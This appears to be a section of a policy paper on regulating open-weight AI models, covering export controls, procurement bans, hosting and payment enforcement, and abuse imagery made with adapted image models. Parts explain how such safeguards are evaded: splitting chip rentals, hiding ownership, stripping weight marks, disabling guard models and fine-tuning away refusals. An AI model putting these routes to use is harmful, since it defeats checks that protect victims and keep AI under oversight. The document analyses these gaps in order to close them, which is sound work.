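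A ban can close this gap by covering derivative models, but legislators then have to decide how much an American company must change a Chinese model before it stops being Chinese. They might borrow the 10% limit from the 2025 export rule. If K3's training took 2 × 10^25 operations, near the top of the Chinese range, the start-up would need to add 2 × 10^24. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a plausible rate for a good chip, this takes about 1.4 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour it would cost

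1.4 million × $2 ≈ $2.8 million.

Under the EU's one-third limit, the extra training would cost about $9 million. A company that wants a large government contract could afford either amount, and the training might not fix whatever worried officials about the original model.

It would be better to count a model as a derivative if its training began from the weights of a listed model, no matter how much training followed. The start-up can determine whether its model meets that test, and it would gain nothing from pointless training. Legislators should treat distillation separately. A model trained on K3's answers contains none of K3's weights, and many American models have probably learned from web pages that Chinese models helped to write. A rule could cover companies that deliberately train on a listed model's answers without requiring every developer to search its training data for such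 answers.

An agency that buys access through an API sees only a product name and the model's answers, so it can't check the model's origin by itself. It could require the seller to name the base model and let an inspector compare the two models' weights. If the start-up has only lightly fine-tuned K3, the two models will have the same structure and very similar weights. The Senate's bill also has a section on a "functional bill of materials" for AI, and such a list of components would be a natural place to record the base model. A seller that lied would risk losing its contracts and facing a fraud case, but officials have no comparable power over someone who runs K3 at home.

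The contract work in the House report would be harder to define. A company that writes software for the army may have programmers who use Cursor and a payroll provider whose chatbot is built on Qwen. The ban would be easier to enforce if it covered only the products the government receives and the tools used to make them.

Whether a derivative is dangerous depends on why officials distrust the original. If they fear that data will reach China, running the model on American servers solves most of the problem. Airbnb has said it used a few Chinese open models only through approved American providers, according to Outlook India. If officials fear hidden flaws or political bias, a new name and an American server don't help, because the fault may still be in the weights. Testing is a better response, along with a ban on uses such as running a power grid, where a flaw the tests missed could do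 serious harm.

These rules cover only government procurement. They can protect the government's own systems, but they would not stop criminals from using K3, so they are not a way to limit proliferation.

### What export law can still control

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that once weights are public, export controls can work only at the right points. One is a closed model on its developer's servers, as the order to Anthropic in June showed. Another is chips, because developers need thousands of them to train a leading model and nobody can copy a chip like a file.

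The United States requires licences to send its most advanced chips to China. In May 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that the requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

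Chinese companies could rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips, as companies built data centres there and sold computing power to Chinese customers. BIS had earlier advised that export rules did not cover this service, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

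The rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 is meant to stop this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give Chinese or other restricted companies more than a set amount of computing power. The requirement applies worldwide, including when the customer rents through an intermediary. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much arithmetic chips can do. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

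The table shows roughly what a Chinese company could do with 750 such chips and no licence, again assuming 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip.

| Task | What it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a model with 100 billion weights on 300 million tokens | 1.8 × 10^20 operations | 10 minutes |
| Train a model on the scale of China's largest | 2 × 10^25 operations | About two years |
| Run Kimi K3 | 24 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory per copy | 31 copies at once |

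The limit therefore makes training a leading model impractically slow but leaves plenty of room to fine-tune and run existing ones. It also depends on who the customer is, not which model they use, so an American start-up or a Malaysian hospital can rent as many chips as it likes to run K3.

A company could try to stay below the limit by renting 700 chips from each of ten operators. This should not work for one big training run, because the rule adds up the chips in data centres that share computing resources or workloads. It might work for ten separate experiments, which together could help a developer find better methods. Customers can also hide who owns them. BIS expects chip suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership and, if the data centre can't provide enough information, to resolve any doubts before shipping.

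Data centres that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS will consider applications case by case, so some large rentals may continue.

The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule appears to regulate the service of providing computing power, which BIS had said it did not control. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. It now claims that its rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023. The bill has passed the House, and Congress could remove much of the doubt by enacting it.

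American policy on selling chips directly to China has been less consistent. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chip licences with case-by-case review. By December, Congress was preparing to tighten the rules again. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that leaders of both chambers had agreed to add three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment to the defence bill. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reports that the House's first draft of one measure would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences.

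Even a consistent policy could only delay future models. The weights of K3 are already public, better methods make the next model cheaper to train, and China is building its own chip industry. Chip controls could weaken Chinese models but also give companies more reason to publish them. Webster notes that developers with too few chips struggle to serve customers while they train their next model. If they publish the weights, other people supply the hardware. A legislator worried mainly about misuse would still gain a longer adaptation buffer.

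### What dependent countries stand to lose

Most countries have no leading AI developer and import nearly all their advanced chips. They can lose access because of a decision in Washington or Beijing that has nothing to do with them, and how much they lose depends on what they rely on.

| What the country relies on | Who can restrict it | What it loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American closed model | The developer or Washington | The model, perhaps within hours | Its own data and software |
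| Chinese open weights | The developer or Beijing | Future versions | The copies it has |
| American chips | Washington | New chips, and some foreign customers for its data centres | The chips it has |

In June, Anthropic's customers abroad lost access to two models. A country that had downloaded K3 would have kept it even if Beijing had banned all further exports, though K3 would gradually have fallen behind newer models. Open weights from a rival power are therefore safer against a loss of access than a hosted model from an ally, but no safer in other ways, since someone still has to check them for flaws and pay for the hardware to run them.

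The November rule also makes it harder for some countries to build that hardware. Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because the Commerce Secretary thinks there is a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will divert them (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Vanguard USA reports an exception for companies headquartered in the United States that meet certain reporting requirements. A Brazilian company that wants to build a national data centre may therefore wait for a chip licence while an American cloud company builds a data centre in the same city without a licence. The American company would then decide who uses the chips in its data centre.

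Southeast Asian data centres may also have to give up large Chinese customers. Those that keep these customers without a licence risk losing access to new chips, and the Commerce Department has warned that it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. The rule has a reasonable purpose, but its costs fall partly on countries that had no say in it and whose companies were following BIS's earlier advice.

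American politicians have noticed that cheap Chinese technology appeals to these countries. Reuters' *US lawmakers seek to undercut Chinese AI and tech sales abroad* (2026) describes a bipartisan Senate bill that would create a $500 million fund to help allied governments buy American AI models, chips and cloud services. According to the bill, reliance on a strategic competitor weakens a government's autonomy because the competitor may compel access to that government's data. Since June, an ally has been able to reply that American models carry a similar risk, because Washington can compel a developer to switch them off. The offer would be more attractive if it included a promise of notice before any restriction, or weights the buyer could keep.

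A government that depends on foreign models can prepare without training its own. It can keep tested copies of several open models, from more than one country, and make sure its most important services can switch to one of them within days. It also needs enough of its own chips to run those services. One copy of K3, for example, takes up three servers. The government should buy the chips in advance, because a licence application may not be decided until after the emergency.

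## Enforce rules after the weights are public

Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall the copies. But most people still need a company's services to find a model, run it, or sell what they make with it. Governments can put duties on those companies and prosecute anyone who uses the model to commit a crime. Buytaert, writing on dri.es, compares this with drunk driving, where the law sets alcohol limits for drivers and requires bars to hold licences they can lose.

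| Point of control | What a law can require | Main cost | Who gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that host models | Remove reported models, block their return, show what each was made from | Staff, and lawful models removed by mistake | People who share files privately |
| Cloud and inference providers | Identify large customers; filter requests where the provider runs the model | Privacy | People with their own hardware or a foreign provider |
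| App stores and payment firms | Refuse apps and sellers with an illegal purpose | Lawful businesses cut off by mistake | Websites, desktop software, cryptocurrency |
| Companies that deploy a model | Limit what it can do, keep logs, report incidents | Slower and more expensive products | Companies that hide what they do |
| The person who does the harm | Obey the criminal law | Police time | People the police never identify |

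Someone who has saved a copy and runs it on a home computer avoids the first four of these at once.

### How offenders adapted open image models

Sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery are a good test of these measures because offenders have used open models to make them for years. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes the open image models of 2021 and 2022 as a major change because people without technical skills could misuse them too.

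The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child abuse imagery online and works to get it removed, explains how offenders adapt these models in *Harm without limits* (2026). Offenders often train a small add-on file, called a LoRA, which changes what an image model produces without altering its original weights. An ordinary home computer is enough to train one, and the files are easy to share and work offline. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 custom models on one dark-web forum, including some that imitated known abuse victims and child actors.

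The IWF calls open models offenders' "tool of choice". Some forums ban members who use cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the provider could trace them. So monitoring deters these offenders, but it also gives them a reason to keep private copies of open models.

The Internet Watch Foundation's counts show how AI-generated child sexual abuse material is changing. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) gives totals for 2025 and the increase since 2024, which can be used to calculate the number of still images. The figure for 2026 comes from Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

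| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | About 4,600 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | Not included |

If the IWF counted the same way in both years, still images fell by about a third in 2025 while videos rose from almost none to thousands. Still images then appeared almost three times as fast in the first half of 2026. The IWF put 65% of the AI videos from 2025 in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

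These figures cover only what the analysts found and assessed, so they also depend on where people looked and what they reported. They exclude material that offenders keep private, and they don't show how much of the material came from open models. However, Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making this material.

The developers of these models have published little about preventing this. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of six image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. The documentation for two of them mentions removing unsafe material from the training data, but none of it mentions testing a modified version or tracing copies.

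### Sites that host models

Hosting sites are the easiest place to start enforcement because they have known owners and many people look for models there. Buytaert wants these sites to be responsible for showing where a model came from and checking that its files are safe. The law could also require them to remove illegal models within a fixed time and prevent the same files from being uploaded again.

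Hosts should also keep a model's restrictions attached to its derivatives. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that limits on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. If a host required uploaders to name the base model, it could automatically copy that model's restrictions to the new page.

Finding illegal models is harder. Casper and colleagues report that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to identify models that break their rules. Checking two million public models for ten minutes each would take about 185 people a full year, and users may upload thousands more every day. Hosts therefore have to rely on automatic checks and reports from the public. Some of their decisions will be wrong, so uploaders need a way to appeal.

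Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* protects a host that did not know it was storing a tool made for child abuse images, provided it removes the tool promptly once it finds out. That is fair to a host with millions of files, but it gives the host a reason not to look for such tools. A legislature could solve this by requiring the largest hosts to search, while still protecting those that search properly and miss one.

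A host may also have to run a suspicious model to learn what it produces, and producing abuse images is a crime. According to the British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, ministers can permit organisations to possess tools that generate such images for purposes such as testing. Other countries that require hosts to search for these tools will need a similar exception.

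Even a host that enforces its rules perfectly controls only its own site. Removing a model there does little to stop forum members who already have copies from sharing them through encrypted networks.

### Tracing modified models and marking weights

A host can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But changing even one weight produces a different hash, so the host needs another way to recognise modified copies.

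One way to trace a model's origin is to compare its weights with those of a suspected parent, because fine-tuning usually leaves the weights similar. Casper and colleagues say that comparing two models takes little computation, but that mapping the family relationships of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Existing methods also work poorly on distilled models and models that combine several parents. A skilled person can also disguise a model's origin.

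A host can enforce a ban on particular models by comparing each new model with the restricted ones, without working out how all its models are related. Suppose it receives 5,000 new models a day and the law lists 20 restricted ones, so it has to make 100,000 comparisons a day. If the test wrongly reported a match once in 10,000 comparisons, staff would have about ten false alarms to check each day, which is manageable.

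Tracing helps much less with abuse imagery. A LoRA add-on usually works with a lawful base model, so identifying the base model doesn't show that the LoRA is illegal. The IWF says the LoRA file sometimes contains captions or filenames from the training images, which could help investigators, but offenders can often remove this information.

Developers can also mark a model before publishing it, for example by training it to give an unusual response to a secret input or by adding a faint pattern to its weights. If the model later turns up under another name, the developer can look for the mark. Casper and colleagues report that marks designed to appear in a model's output can become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging or compression. Some marks in the weights last longer, but distillation or a combination of changes can still defeat them.

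A mark in a public model also can't identify who misused it, because everyone downloaded the same file. Tse and colleagues think tracing and marking still make anonymous misuse harder. Both methods are probably most useful against a company that lies about its base model, since an inspector can demand the company's weights. They are unlikely to catch someone who never shows anyone their copy.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

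Much of this enforcement depends on one company, Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026. According to The Next Web, Nvidia promised to leave it open.

The purchase could help enforcement, because Nvidia has the money and computing power to check far more models and is under the jurisdiction of American courts. But Nvidia also sells the chips that people use to run open models. It has little to gain from hosting abuse tools, but removing a powerful and popular model could reduce its chip sales. Nvidia also publishes its own models, so competitors may wonder whether it will treat theirs equally.

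The American government also has more influence over Nvidia than it had over Hugging Face, because Nvidia needs licences to sell its best chips in some countries. Officials could use this influence to get foreign models removed without a formal order, much as they influenced OpenAI's choice of customers in June. Chinese developers might then move to a Chinese host such as ModelScope, where American rules would be harder to enforce.

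A law should therefore apply to every host above a certain size, whoever owns it. Each host should publish what it removes and why, and let an outside auditor check a sample of its decisions. If a host changes owners, regulators should make sure the new owner keeps publishing the download counts and records of derivatives that researchers rely on.

### Cloud and inference providers

An inference provider, which hosts a model for its customers, can filter requests and close accounts in nearly the same way as the developer of a closed model. A cloud company that only rents out machines usually knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but not what they are doing with them. The law should therefore require more of inference providers than of these cloud companies.

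For cloud companies, identity checks on large customers make the most sense. A law requiring a check for anyone renting 16 or more linked accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each would cover most people who rent machines to run Kimi K3, which needs at least 18, and exempt most students. Legislators would have to review the limit often as smaller models catch up. The check would not affect the use of image models that already run on home computers.

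Cloud companies could go further and inspect what their customers run, but hospitals and law firms often choose open models to keep their data private. A better rule would let investigators demand records about a particular suspect, with a judge's approval.

Inference providers can watch for misuse without inspecting private copies elsewhere. Tse and colleagues suggest studying abuse of similar closed services to learn how people might misuse downloaded models, and sharing warnings between companies. If one provider notices a new kind of fraud, for example, the others can look for it too.

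Customers can get around these checks with false identities, resold accounts or a provider in another country. A determined criminal needs only one careless provider, so identity checks work best when many countries adopt them.

### App stores and payment firms

App stores matter most for people who want a harmful tool but don't know how to run a model. "Nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude, are made for these users. The IWF reports that a single app can now do what used to take several tools and technical skill. Governments could require app stores to reject such apps, verify developers' identities and remove everything a repeat offender publishes. Developers could still offer these tools through websites or as desktop software, but fewer people would come across them.

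Payment firms can put pressure on businesses that app stores don't control. In May 2025 payment companies pressured Civitai, a site where people share image models, into banning models made to imitate real people. That July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. The payment companies had changed one site's policy within weeks but had no such influence over people who copied the files elsewhere for free.

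Sellers can also avoid card companies by taking cryptocurrency. The IWF quotes an advertisement for abuse videos whose seller accepted only Litecoin. Governments can require the exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money to identify their customers, but this does not affect offenders who swap files without payment.

The main harm is to lawful businesses. A payment firm earns little from any single website, so it may drop a legal one to avoid trouble. To keep a few private companies from deciding what people may publish, legislators should say exactly which services are illegal and require payment firms to give reasons when they drop a site and to hear appeals.

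### Companies that deploy a model

A company that builds a product on an open model decides what the model can do in practice. Buytaert lists the company's choices, including which data and tools the model can use, which actions need a person's approval and what the system records. For example, if a model sends a request to delete an article from a website, the website's software can block the deletion, require an editor's approval or make sure the article can be restored.

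These duties work regardless of who trained the model. Rules could require a photo-editing company to block sexual edits of real people, test the block before launch and keep enough records to investigate complaints. They could also require a guard model, a separate program that screens requests and answers. A criminal would switch it off, but Tse and colleagues point out that guard models still prevent accidental misuse and deter unskilled abusers.

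Companies should repeat their tests whenever they fine-tune a model, because even harmless training data can weaken its refusals. They should also record which base model each product uses. If researchers find a flaw in a popular base model, a regulator could use these records to warn the companies that depend on it.

Britain may soon extend such duties. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* explains that the government could apply many duties from its online safety law to AI services. Small companies would find this expensive, so the duties should depend on what a product can do. A program that sorts invoices doesn't need the same tests as one that edits photos of people.

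Honest companies will mostly comply because they have customers and assets to lose. A fraudulent company can hide its model and its records, and an employee can run a private copy at home. In both cases the government has to rely on criminal law.

### The person who does the harm

Recent laws on sexual images reach different people, and none of them reaches everyone.

| Law | Whom it reaches | What it leaves out |
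|---|---|---|
| EU ban, from 2 December 2026 | Companies that supply or professionally use AI systems for making these images | Purely personal use |
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images without consent, and platforms that leave them up | Images that nobody publishes, and the models themselves |
| UK offence for child abuse image generators | Anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies one | General image models, and hosts that act promptly |
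| UK offence of creating intimate images | Anyone who makes or requests a fake one of another person without consent | Supplying the tool |

The EU ban is part of the AI Act. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices, so the supplier of a nudify tool can't avoid the ban by publishing the tool under a free licence. But the Act puts no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so they have to be dealt with under each country's criminal law. The Internet Watch Foundation reported in March 2026 that the EU was still negotiating a directive that would make it a crime to create, possess or distribute models designed for child abuse imagery.

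The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, covers both real and AI-generated images. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. This helps victims whichever model the offender used, but they have to find the image first, and the offender can still make another. The IWF notes that no American federal law explicitly bans image generators made to produce child abuse images. One federal court has ruled that the Constitution may protect private possession of AI-made abuse images, though not their production.

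Britain goes furthest in covering copies that people keep privately. Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received royal assent on 29 April, anyone who possesses a tool "made or adapted" for creating child abuse images can go to prison for up to five years. The definition of a tool includes programs, electronic information and services, so it should cover a set of weights or a LoRA. The offence probably doesn't cover an ordinary image model that nobody has adapted. As of 28 July 2026, the official text marked the section as not yet in force.

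The Act also bans nudification tools, but lawyers differ on whether the offence covers possession. Osborne Clarke says it does, while Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act* lists only making, adapting and supplying the tools. If that list is complete, a person could legally keep such a tool but would commit a separate offence by using it on someone without their consent. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) reports that the separate offence came into force after people used Grok, a hosted service, to make sexualised images.

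A possession offence lets police act when they find an illegal model on someone's computer, even if they can't prove what the person made with it. But they must first find the computer, which usually takes another lead, such as a payment, a shared file or a victim's complaint. Many offenders leave such leads. Britain's National Crime Agency says police arrest nearly 1,000 people a month for online child sexual abuse of all kinds. Someone who never shares or sells anything is much harder to catch.

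Many people who make sexual deepfakes are much easier to find. In 2024, fake sexual images of students spread through Telegram groups linked to more than 200 schools and universities in South Korea. The IWF reports that over 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers. South Korea then made it a crime even to possess or view sexual deepfakes. Warnings at school and a realistic chance of punishment may deter teenagers from targeting classmates, even if they have little effect on members of dark-web forums.

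Victims also need a quick way to report images. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) describes 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from British children who believed someone had faked or altered sexual images of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Not all of these images involved AI, but children need the same help getting them removed either way.

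### Protection that doesn't depend on the model

Faster software updates protect people whether an attacker uses an open model, a closed one or none. GLM-5.3 can turn some published fixes into attacks, so the delay between publishing a fix and installing it has become more dangerous. If an attacker needs two days to build an attack from a fix, a hospital that updates its computers monthly could be exposed for 28 days, while one that updates within three days would be exposed for only one.

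Software makers can help by preparing the update before they reveal the flaw. Buytaert describes how Drupal's security team keeps a reported flaw private while it prepares a fix, then publishes the fix and a warning together. Open-source developers should also avoid putting a change that reveals the flaw in their public code days before users can install it.

Governments could require automatic updates for ordinary devices and set deadlines for operators of hospitals, power grids and water systems to install updates. Governments would have to pay for some of this work. A hospital can't update a scanner without checking that it still works, and some old machines no longer get updates, so they need to be replaced or isolated from the internet. Fast updates also don't protect anyone from a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

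In biology, a government can monitor the materials an attacker needs. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins, and check who the customer is. Tse and colleagues list making these checks mandatory among the measures that make society more resilient to AI. Most legitimate customers would notice little, though researchers who work on dangerous diseases would face more questions and some delays.

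Even if most companies voluntarily screen their DNA orders, an attacker can go to one that doesn't. He might also divide an order between several companies so that none sees enough to become suspicious, or buy a machine that makes DNA in his own laboratory. The law should therefore cover every supplier, including those that sell the machines, and let companies compare suspicious orders without revealing all their customers' research. Countries would also have to restrict imports from suppliers that don't screen. An attacker can hide his copy of a model, but if he needs someone else to make the DNA, that supplier has a chance to stop him.
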